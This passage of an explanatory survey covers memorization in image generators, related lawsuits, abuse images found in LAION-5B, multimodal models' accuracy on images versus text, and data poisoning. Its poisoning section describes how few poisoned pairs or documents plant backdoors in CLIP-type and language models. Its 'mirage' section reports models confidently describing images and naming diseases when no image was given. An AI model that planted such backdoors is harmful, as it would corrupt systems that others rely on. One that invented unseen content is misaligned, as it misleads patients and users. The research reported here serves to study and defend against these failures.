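Removing duplicates should help, but it isn't a complete solution. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, and found that systems with de-duplicated training sets still produced what he calls "template verbatims", which reproduce most of a training picture but vary part of it. A shop's photographs of one sofa in ten fabrics could have this effect, because a filter for exact duplicates would keep all ten.

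Nobody outside OpenAI could properly repeat these experiments on DALL-E 3. OpenAI did not publish the training pictures or their captions, and GPT-4 rewrote prompts, which made it hard to send the model an exact caption. DALL-E 3 was a large diffusion model, so it may well have memorized some pictures, but there is no comparable count of them.

### Famous characters and famous faces

The best-known evidence about DALL-E 3 comes from *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen. They report that DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, produced recognisable characters but not copied film frames. The prompt "animated toys" produced several such characters. Midjourney v6  
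produced pictures nearly identical to shots from well-known films when given short prompts, in some cases just the word "screencap".

The Decoder lists further examples from Microsoft Designer, another product that used DALL-E 3. They include SpongeBob SquarePants, from the prompt "animated sponge", and C-3PO, from "golden droid from a classic sci-fi movie". The same prompts gave unproblematic pictures in ChatGPT, which had stronger safeguards. The image generator could therefore draw the characters, but whether users received them depended on the service around it.

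A new picture of SpongeBob wouldn't usually count as a copy under the strict definition, because it doesn't match any one training picture. It may still infringe copyright or a trademark. Marcus and Southen describe such examples as proof that copying can happen. Because they picked their prompts by hand, their results can't be used to estimate how often it does.

An early version of DALL-E 3 also sometimes drew an identifiable celebrity when the prompt mentioned only "a famous pop-star". OpenAI tested 500 prompts that asked for public figures, and 2.5% of the early version's pictures contained one. The launch version, which had more safeguards, produced none. About 0.7% of another 500 prompts, chosen from real use because they were likely to cause problems, still led to a picture of a public figure.

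CLIP learned from its training data to link faces with names, though it can't reproduce the pictures themselves because it doesn't generate images. OpenAI tested its ViT-L/14 version on photographs of celebrities without training it for the task. The model chose the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 names, and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. OpenAI expected future models to need fewer pictures of a person to make the link, which would allow them to identify less famous people.

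### What the courts have decided

Whether a model contains copies of its training data is also a legal question. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in the United Kingdom. The High Court held on November 4, 2025 that the model was not an "infringing copy", because it had never contained or stored the works, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point, over generated pictures that included its watermark.

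The ruling did not settle whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful. Getty dropped that claim because the evidence suggested that the training took place outside the UK, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to take its remaining copyright claim to the Court of Appeal.

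For most pictures, the technical evidence supports the court's description. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues tested had 890 million parameters and 160 million training images, or between five and six parameters per image, which is far too few to store each picture separately. But the description fits less well for the 109 pictures that the model could reproduce almost exactly, since it must have kept enough information to do so.

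A larger American case is still under way. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on June 11, 2025, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). This should give the studios' lawyers the access to training data that outside researchers have lacked. In November, the trial judge indicated he was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney had encouraged users to make infringing pictures, according to Clough's *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (2026).

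### Copies in language models

Language models also memorize some of their training data. Marcus and Southen mention research in which language models gave out email addresses and phone numbers. They also cite the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, which showed GPT-4 continuing some of the newspaper's articles almost word for word when given their opening words.

Similar conditions seem to favour memorization in language models and diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger and more accurate language models leaked more of their training data, and they found a similar pattern in small diffusion models. As the quality of the pictures improved, the share of training images that the researchers could identify as such rose from 7% to nearly 100%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

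The published rates don't show whether language models or image generators copy more. Researchers count matching word sequences in text but near-identical pictures in images, and both counts depend on which prompts they try. The prompts also differ, since someone can give a language model the first lines of an article to continue, but a caption contains no part of the picture. Copying is easier to check in text, because a search for one distinctive sentence may be enough.

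Legal disputes over text are also continuing. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright. The case concerns news articles. Such cases don't always involve memorization, because a chatbot can also reproduce an article it has just found on the web.

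### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Web datasets are too large to check by hand, and seriously harmful material can get into them. In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the public collection of more than 5 billion image-caption pairs used to train Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside checks confirmed about a third of them.

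According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly used software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and they did not view the images themselves. This method can't find images that nobody has reported, so the real number of abuse images may have been higher.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The dataset consists of links and captions, so the clean-up could not delete pictures that people had already downloaded or change models they had already trained. LAION's CLIP filter couldn't have prevented the problem, because an illegal picture can match its caption.

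Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's own filtering of DALL-E 3's training data worked, because the data are private.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker can also add harmful examples to a dataset, which researchers call data poisoning. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested this on CLIP-type models they trained themselves, mainly on a dataset of 3 million captioned images.

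The first experiment tested whether poisoned pairs could make the model give one particular photograph a chosen wrong label. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million did so 40% of the time. The second experiment created a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, in this case a small patterned patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, adding the patch to a picture produced the chosen wrong label 50% of the time.

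Unlike the written words in a typographic attack, the patch has no effect on a model trained on clean data. In the poisoned model, pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures. Poisoning did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

Poisoning CLIP can also affect systems built on it. When the first attack worked on CLIP's zero-shot labels, it also worked on a classifier trained on its embeddings. The backdoor, however, sometimes affected the zero-shot labels but not the classifier.

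These models were much smaller than OpenAI's CLIP and learned from far less data. If poisoning CLIP took the same share, 0.01%, an attacker would need to poison 40,000 of its 400 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis's results don't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters. Poisoning 15 pairs in a dataset of 15 million worked 20% of the time, while poisoning 3 in 3 million, the same share, worked 40% of the time. However, the two datasets also differed in other ways.

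*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) points out that many methods for finding poisoned examples depend on class labels, which captioned images don't have. CLIP-type models are harder to defend in this respect.

For language models, there is better evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaved normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

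| | CLIP-type model, one photograph | CLIP-type model, trigger patch | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 3 pairs | 300 pairs | 250 documents |
| Share of training data | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.00016% to 0.0035% |
| What changed | One photograph gets a chosen wrong label | Pictures with the patch get a chosen wrong label | The model writes gibberish after the trigger |
| Success | 40% | 50% | Every model size tested |

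The two kinds of model may not be equally vulnerable, even though 300 pairs and 250 documents are similar counts. A poisoned document averaged about 1,680 tokens, while a caption is usually a single sentence. The documents were also meant to make a model produce gibberish, while the pairs were meant to produce one particular wrong answer. Souly and colleagues tested a more specific change, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. Carlini and Terzis had to train a new model for every trial, so they tried only three amounts of poisoned data for the patch, on one dataset. A closer comparison would need CLIP-type models trained on datasets of very different sizes, with the same number of poisoned pairs in each.

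## Do models answer worse from an image than from the same content in text?

Most models answer worse from an image, but the gap depends on the model and the kind of image. GPT-5.2, a leading OpenAI model at the start of 2026, did only slightly worse when researchers showed it short printed questions as images. The gap is usually larger when models have to recognise things in pictures. Some models also confidently describe pictures they were never given.

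Testing models on the same content as an image and as text is the cleanest comparison with language-only models, because the question stays the same and often the model does too. Comparing CLIP with a language-only model changes the task, the training data and the design at once, so it is hard to tell which causes a difference.

CLIP cannot answer questions and DALL-E 3 could not accept images, so the evidence comes from multimodal language models. It applies most closely to models connected with CLIP or DALL-E 3, such as LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, and GPT-4 with vision, which OpenAI used to grade DALL-E 3's images. It is only indirect evidence about CLIP's similarity scores, and it doesn't show how well DALL-E 3 generated images.

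### One question in four forms

Researchers usually measure the loss in percentage points:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy from text} - \text{accuracy from images}$$

**Example – Counting rabbits**

A small grid has a rabbit, a cat and a dog in its top row, and a dog and two rabbits in its bottom row. The question is how many rabbits there are, and the answer is always three.

| Form | What the model receives | What it has to do before counting |
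|---|---|---|
| Text | Six typed words | Nothing, since the words name the animals |
| Image of the text | A picture of the same six words | Read the words |
| Picture | Six drawings of animals | Recognise each animal |
| Picture and text | The drawings and the typed words | Use either one |

If the model recognises each drawing correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 89% of the time. It could therefore lose accuracy on the drawings even if it counts perfectly. (The figures are invented.)

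The typed grid is easier than the drawings because someone has already recognised the animals. Some loss of accuracy on the drawings is therefore unsurprising, and the most useful studies separately check whether the model could read or recognise what was in the image.

### Grids, maps and mazes

In *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2024) used a test called SpatialEval, which included animal grids like this one, maps of invented places, and mazes with the route marked. Each item came as text, a picture or both, and each question had four possible answers. The table shows results for two of the leading models of the time.

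| Task and model | Text | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, GPT-4o | 98.6% | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Grid, Claude 3 Opus | 95.7% | 45.5% | 88.8% |
| Map, GPT-4o | 61.6% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Map, Claude 3 Opus | 61.9% | 34.8% | 60.6% |
| Maze, GPT-4o | 35.3% | 41.0% | 38.2% |
| Maze, Claude 3 Opus | 27.7% | 16.3% | 33.2% |

Text was clearly better for the grids, but GPT-4o did slightly better on the mazes from the picture. The text version drew each maze with typed characters, which a model receives in sequence, so it has to work out which characters are above or below each other. Whether text or an image works better therefore depends on how naturally it fits the task. Wang and colleagues ran each commercial model only once, so small differences may not mean much.

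The researchers also tested whether open models used the picture when the text already contained the answer. On the grids, LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 20.1 points higher with the text alone than with the text and a matching picture. On the mazes, another version of LLaVA was 6.5 points more accurate when random noise replaced the correct picture.

The gap was largest on real photographs. Language-only models given a detailed caption, averaging more than 1,000 words, answered 72% to 88% of the questions correctly. Multimodal models given only the photograph answered 33% to 45% correctly. This comparison favours text, because the person who wrote the caption had already described the objects and where they were.

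### Printed questions as images

Using images of printed text removes most of the difficulty of recognising objects. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as an image of the text, and with one part in each form. Each model also had to copy out the text in the image. The main results include only questions that the model copied correctly, so misreading shouldn't explain the differences between its answers.

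The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The last column gives the share of questions for which the model chose the same answer in all three forms.

| Model | Text | Image of the text | Same answer in all forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 85.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
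| Phi-4 | 47.0% | 31.4% | 8.8% |

A model can be equally accurate with text and images but still answer individual questions differently. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored almost the same in both formats, but on about one question in six its answer depended on whether the content was given as text or as an image.

Average consistency over four sets of questions ranged from 6.6% for the weakest model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Some of GPT-5-mini's inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, because van Sprang and colleagues couldn't turn off its randomness. They also set GPT-5-mini to minimal reasoning and turned off Claude Haiku 4.5's thinking mode, so both might do better in normal use.

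A harder version of the test used ten images of each question, with different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini's consistency fell to 67.6%, and the best model reached only 72.1%. Much of this drop could come from comparing more answers. If a model's answer to each image independently matched its answer to the text 96% of the time, all ten would match 66% of the time.

Image input adds a large continuous space of small changes that can alter a model's output, which discrete text lacks.

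### When models skip the working

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, looked for the cause of the gap in seven models. They compared five ways of giving the models a question, and the table shows three of these for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the last column, the model copied out the text from the image and then received its own copy as a typed question.

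| Model | Text | Image of the text | Copy out first, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the problems in the images, because it solved nearly all of them from its own text copies. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the problem came as an image, often skipping the calculation. In their analysis of more than 4,000 errors, mistakes in calculation and answer format became more common with images, while mistakes in concepts and reasoning did not.

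Some scores probably also reflect the prompts. InternVL3-8B did better from its copies than from the original text, although a copy cannot contain more information. Pixtral-12B, another model in the study, scored 3.8% from the original text and 55.1% from its copies, which suggests that the format of the question or answer affected its score.

GPT-5.2 was almost as accurate from images as from text on four sets of printed questions, with image scores between 2.2 points lower and 0.7 points higher. But on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia articles, its accuracy fell from 97.5% with text to 85.5% with a screenshot of the page, and to 71.7% when the instructions were in the image too. A screenshot may contain more than the passage that holds the answer, so part of this drop could come from having more to search.

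The gap reversed on questions about scientific articles, where all five models tested did better from images of the original pages than from the text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the text and 77.3% from the page images. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have seen many such pages in training. The models did worse when the same text appeared in an artificial image, which supports this explanation.

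The two studies of printed text disagree about fonts. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, and that a handwriting font reduced it most. Van Sprang and colleagues found that the font made little difference. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to measuring accuracy instead of consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues reported accuracy as well. The choice of fonts may matter more, since a tidy cursive font is much easier to read than untidy handwriting.

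### From printed words to pictures

The loss is usually larger when the model has to recognise a picture. Van Sprang and colleagues tested this with chess positions, given as text, a computer-drawn diagram or a photograph of a real board. One of the yes-or-no questions was whether the white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move.

| Model | Text | Diagram | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 94.0% | 61.5% |
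| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.3% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 75.7% | 74.2% | 62.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 75.8% | 60.1% | 58.4% |

GPT-5-mini scored almost as well from a clean diagram as from text, but lost 35 points on photographs, where it did little better than random guessing. InternVL3-14B was just as accurate on MMLU from images as from text, but lost almost 16 points even on the diagrams. A model that does well on images of text may therefore do badly on other images.

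In *TokenSwap* (2026), Hua, Bishop and colleagues replaced individual words in MMLU questions with pictures. For example, they replaced the words "cards" and "aces" in a question about drawing aces from a pack of cards. The test has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The gap ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 points.

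Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the longer input does not explain the drop in accuracy with pictures. Replacing each word with an image of the written word caused a much smaller loss than replacing it with a picture of the thing it names. Most of the difficulty therefore came from recognising the pictures.

The pictures didn't always make the intended word clear. When two people tried to pick it from four options for a sample of the pictures, they were right 92% and 89% of the time. At 92% per picture, a person would misidentify at least one of four pictures in 28% of questions, though the surrounding text would often help. The researchers also kept only questions that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could answer from the text, with no similar requirement for the picture version. This could make the gap look larger, and a gap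 as small as Gemini 3 Flash's may come mostly from how the test was built.

Models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. It widened the gap for one Qwen model by about 3 points and narrowed it for a larger one by a similar amount.

The newest models in these comparisons include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, so the results don't show how large the gap is for the best models of late 2026. Researchers were still studying the gap in November, when *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) appeared.

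### Invented objects and simple shapes

Some failures, such as naming an object that isn't in the image, can happen only when a model has an image to describe. A language-only model can also invent facts, but it has no image for them to contradict. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that CHAIR (2018) and POPE (2023) test for invented objects, and that later studies also cover false attributes and relations.

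A test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture has to ask about absent objects as well as present ones. If the questions asked only about objects in the picture, a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, it would score 50%.

The best models of late 2026 may still describe objects that aren't in the image. Scores on these older tests would be weak evidence either way, because a model can learn to pass a well-known yes-or-no test and still add a false detail to a long description.

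Multimodal models have also failed on very simple drawings. *Vision language models are blind* found in 2024 that they often couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. GPT-5-mini scored 94.0% on chess diagrams, which suggests that clean drawings had become much easier for some models by the end of 2025. But this is only indirect evidence about overlapping circles, because chess pieces are familiar objects in fixed squares. It also doesn't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still make this mistake.

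### Familiar pictures with a detail changed

A model may answer from memory if a picture looks familiar. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered well-known images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The leading models of the time averaged only 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of picture, including animals, chess and other game boards, and optical illusions.

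The ordinary version of such a question wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that has memorized that the Adidas logo has three stripes can answer correctly without counting them.

Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, which suggests that the background helped trigger the remembered answer. Longer reasoning raised counting accuracy to about 40%, but accuracy fell when the reasoning became longer still. These results are from May 2025, too old to show how often the best models of late 2026 make this mistake, and more recent reasoning models might check the picture more carefully.

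Vo and colleagues point out that remembered knowledge can mislead language models too. But a sentence saying that a logo has four stripes gives the model the number, while a model shown a picture has to count the stripes. DALL-E 3's trouble drawing a horse riding an astronaut may be related.

### Pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models questions about images without attaching any. More than 60% of the time on average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image without expressing doubt. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly add in tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did this more often than older ones.

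The researchers call these descriptions mirages, and in medicine they could do harm. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image without being given the image, it often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named diseases more often. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload might receive a frightening diagnosis based on no image.

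Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six widely used tests. Four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, so much of a high score on these tests may come from the wording of the questions. Guessing accounts for part of the retained accuracy. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed among four options without them would still keep 31% of its original accuracy.

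Asadi and colleagues trained a small language-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists on average. Training on questions in the same style gave it an advantage, so the result mainly shows that the test was a poor measure of the ability to read X-rays.

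GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A test designer who uses such guesses to find questions that don't need an image could therefore miss some.

Mirages were still a problem in October 2026, when *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposed a way to train models not to produce them. In that study, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions, a figure that overstates what any one model could do. It may be possible to detect mirages, because the experiments in *Mirage Probes* found signs of them in models' internal numbers.

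### Why images cost accuracy

Loss of detail in the image encoder could explain some of the failures. It is consistent with GPT-5-mini scoring much lower on photographs of chess boards than on diagrams, and with some models misreading printed text at low resolution. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 57.4% of the questions correctly at the lowest of three resolutions, compared with 94.3% at the highest. But the encoder can't be the whole explanation, since van Sprang and colleagues found inconsistent answers even when the model had copied the text correctly. Other studies, including those that followed *Eyes Wide Shut?*, found details in the encoder's output that the language model failed to use.

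The language model's expectations can also outweigh the picture. This is the best explanation for the altered logos, and it is the only one of these explanations that fits mirages, where there is no image for the encoder to lose detail from. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that ordinary training permits this. Let $\theta^*$ be the model with the lowest possible training loss $L$, and $\theta_{\text{text}}$ the best model that ignores images. If images do little to help predict the answers in the training data, the difference in loss is at most a small number $\varepsilon$:

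$$L(\theta_{\text{text}}) - L(\theta^*) \le \varepsilon$$

Training then does little to favor a model that uses the image. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them. The argument applies to some subjects more than others. Across the study's ten domains, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, and a model that ignored images would do very badly in the domains with the largest gains.

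A model's expectations can't easily explain its errors on material with no familiar answer. Van Sprang and colleagues wrote new sets of equations, and one Gemma model solved 84.0% of them from text but 76.0% from images. A few models, including Phi-4, did better from images.

Another possible cause is that models get little training on visual detail. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found little reliable information about spatial relations in the LAION-2B dataset. Giving more weight to captions with prepositions did not solve the problem, nor did fine-tuning models on the researchers' own spatial examples. More training of the same kind seems to help only slowly. Hua and colleagues estimate that ten times more computing power narrows the gap by 2.8 points, though their data came from older open models.

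Changing the training examples has worked better. Sun and colleagues had models solve problems from text, then fine-tuned them to write the same solutions when the problem came as an image. Accuracy from images rose to match or exceed accuracy from text. This suggests that some models needed training in solving problems shown as images more than they needed better image recognition. Hua and colleagues narrowed the gap they had found by adding training text in which pictures replaced some words.

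Van Sprang and colleagues also found that models whose internal representations of a picture and its name were more alike tended to give more consistent answers. This is only a correlation, and the researchers leave open whether making the representations more alike would improve the answers. In CLIP, too, images and texts occupy different regions of the space they are meant to share, which may partly explain why even a well-matched picture and caption often have a similarity of only about 0.3.
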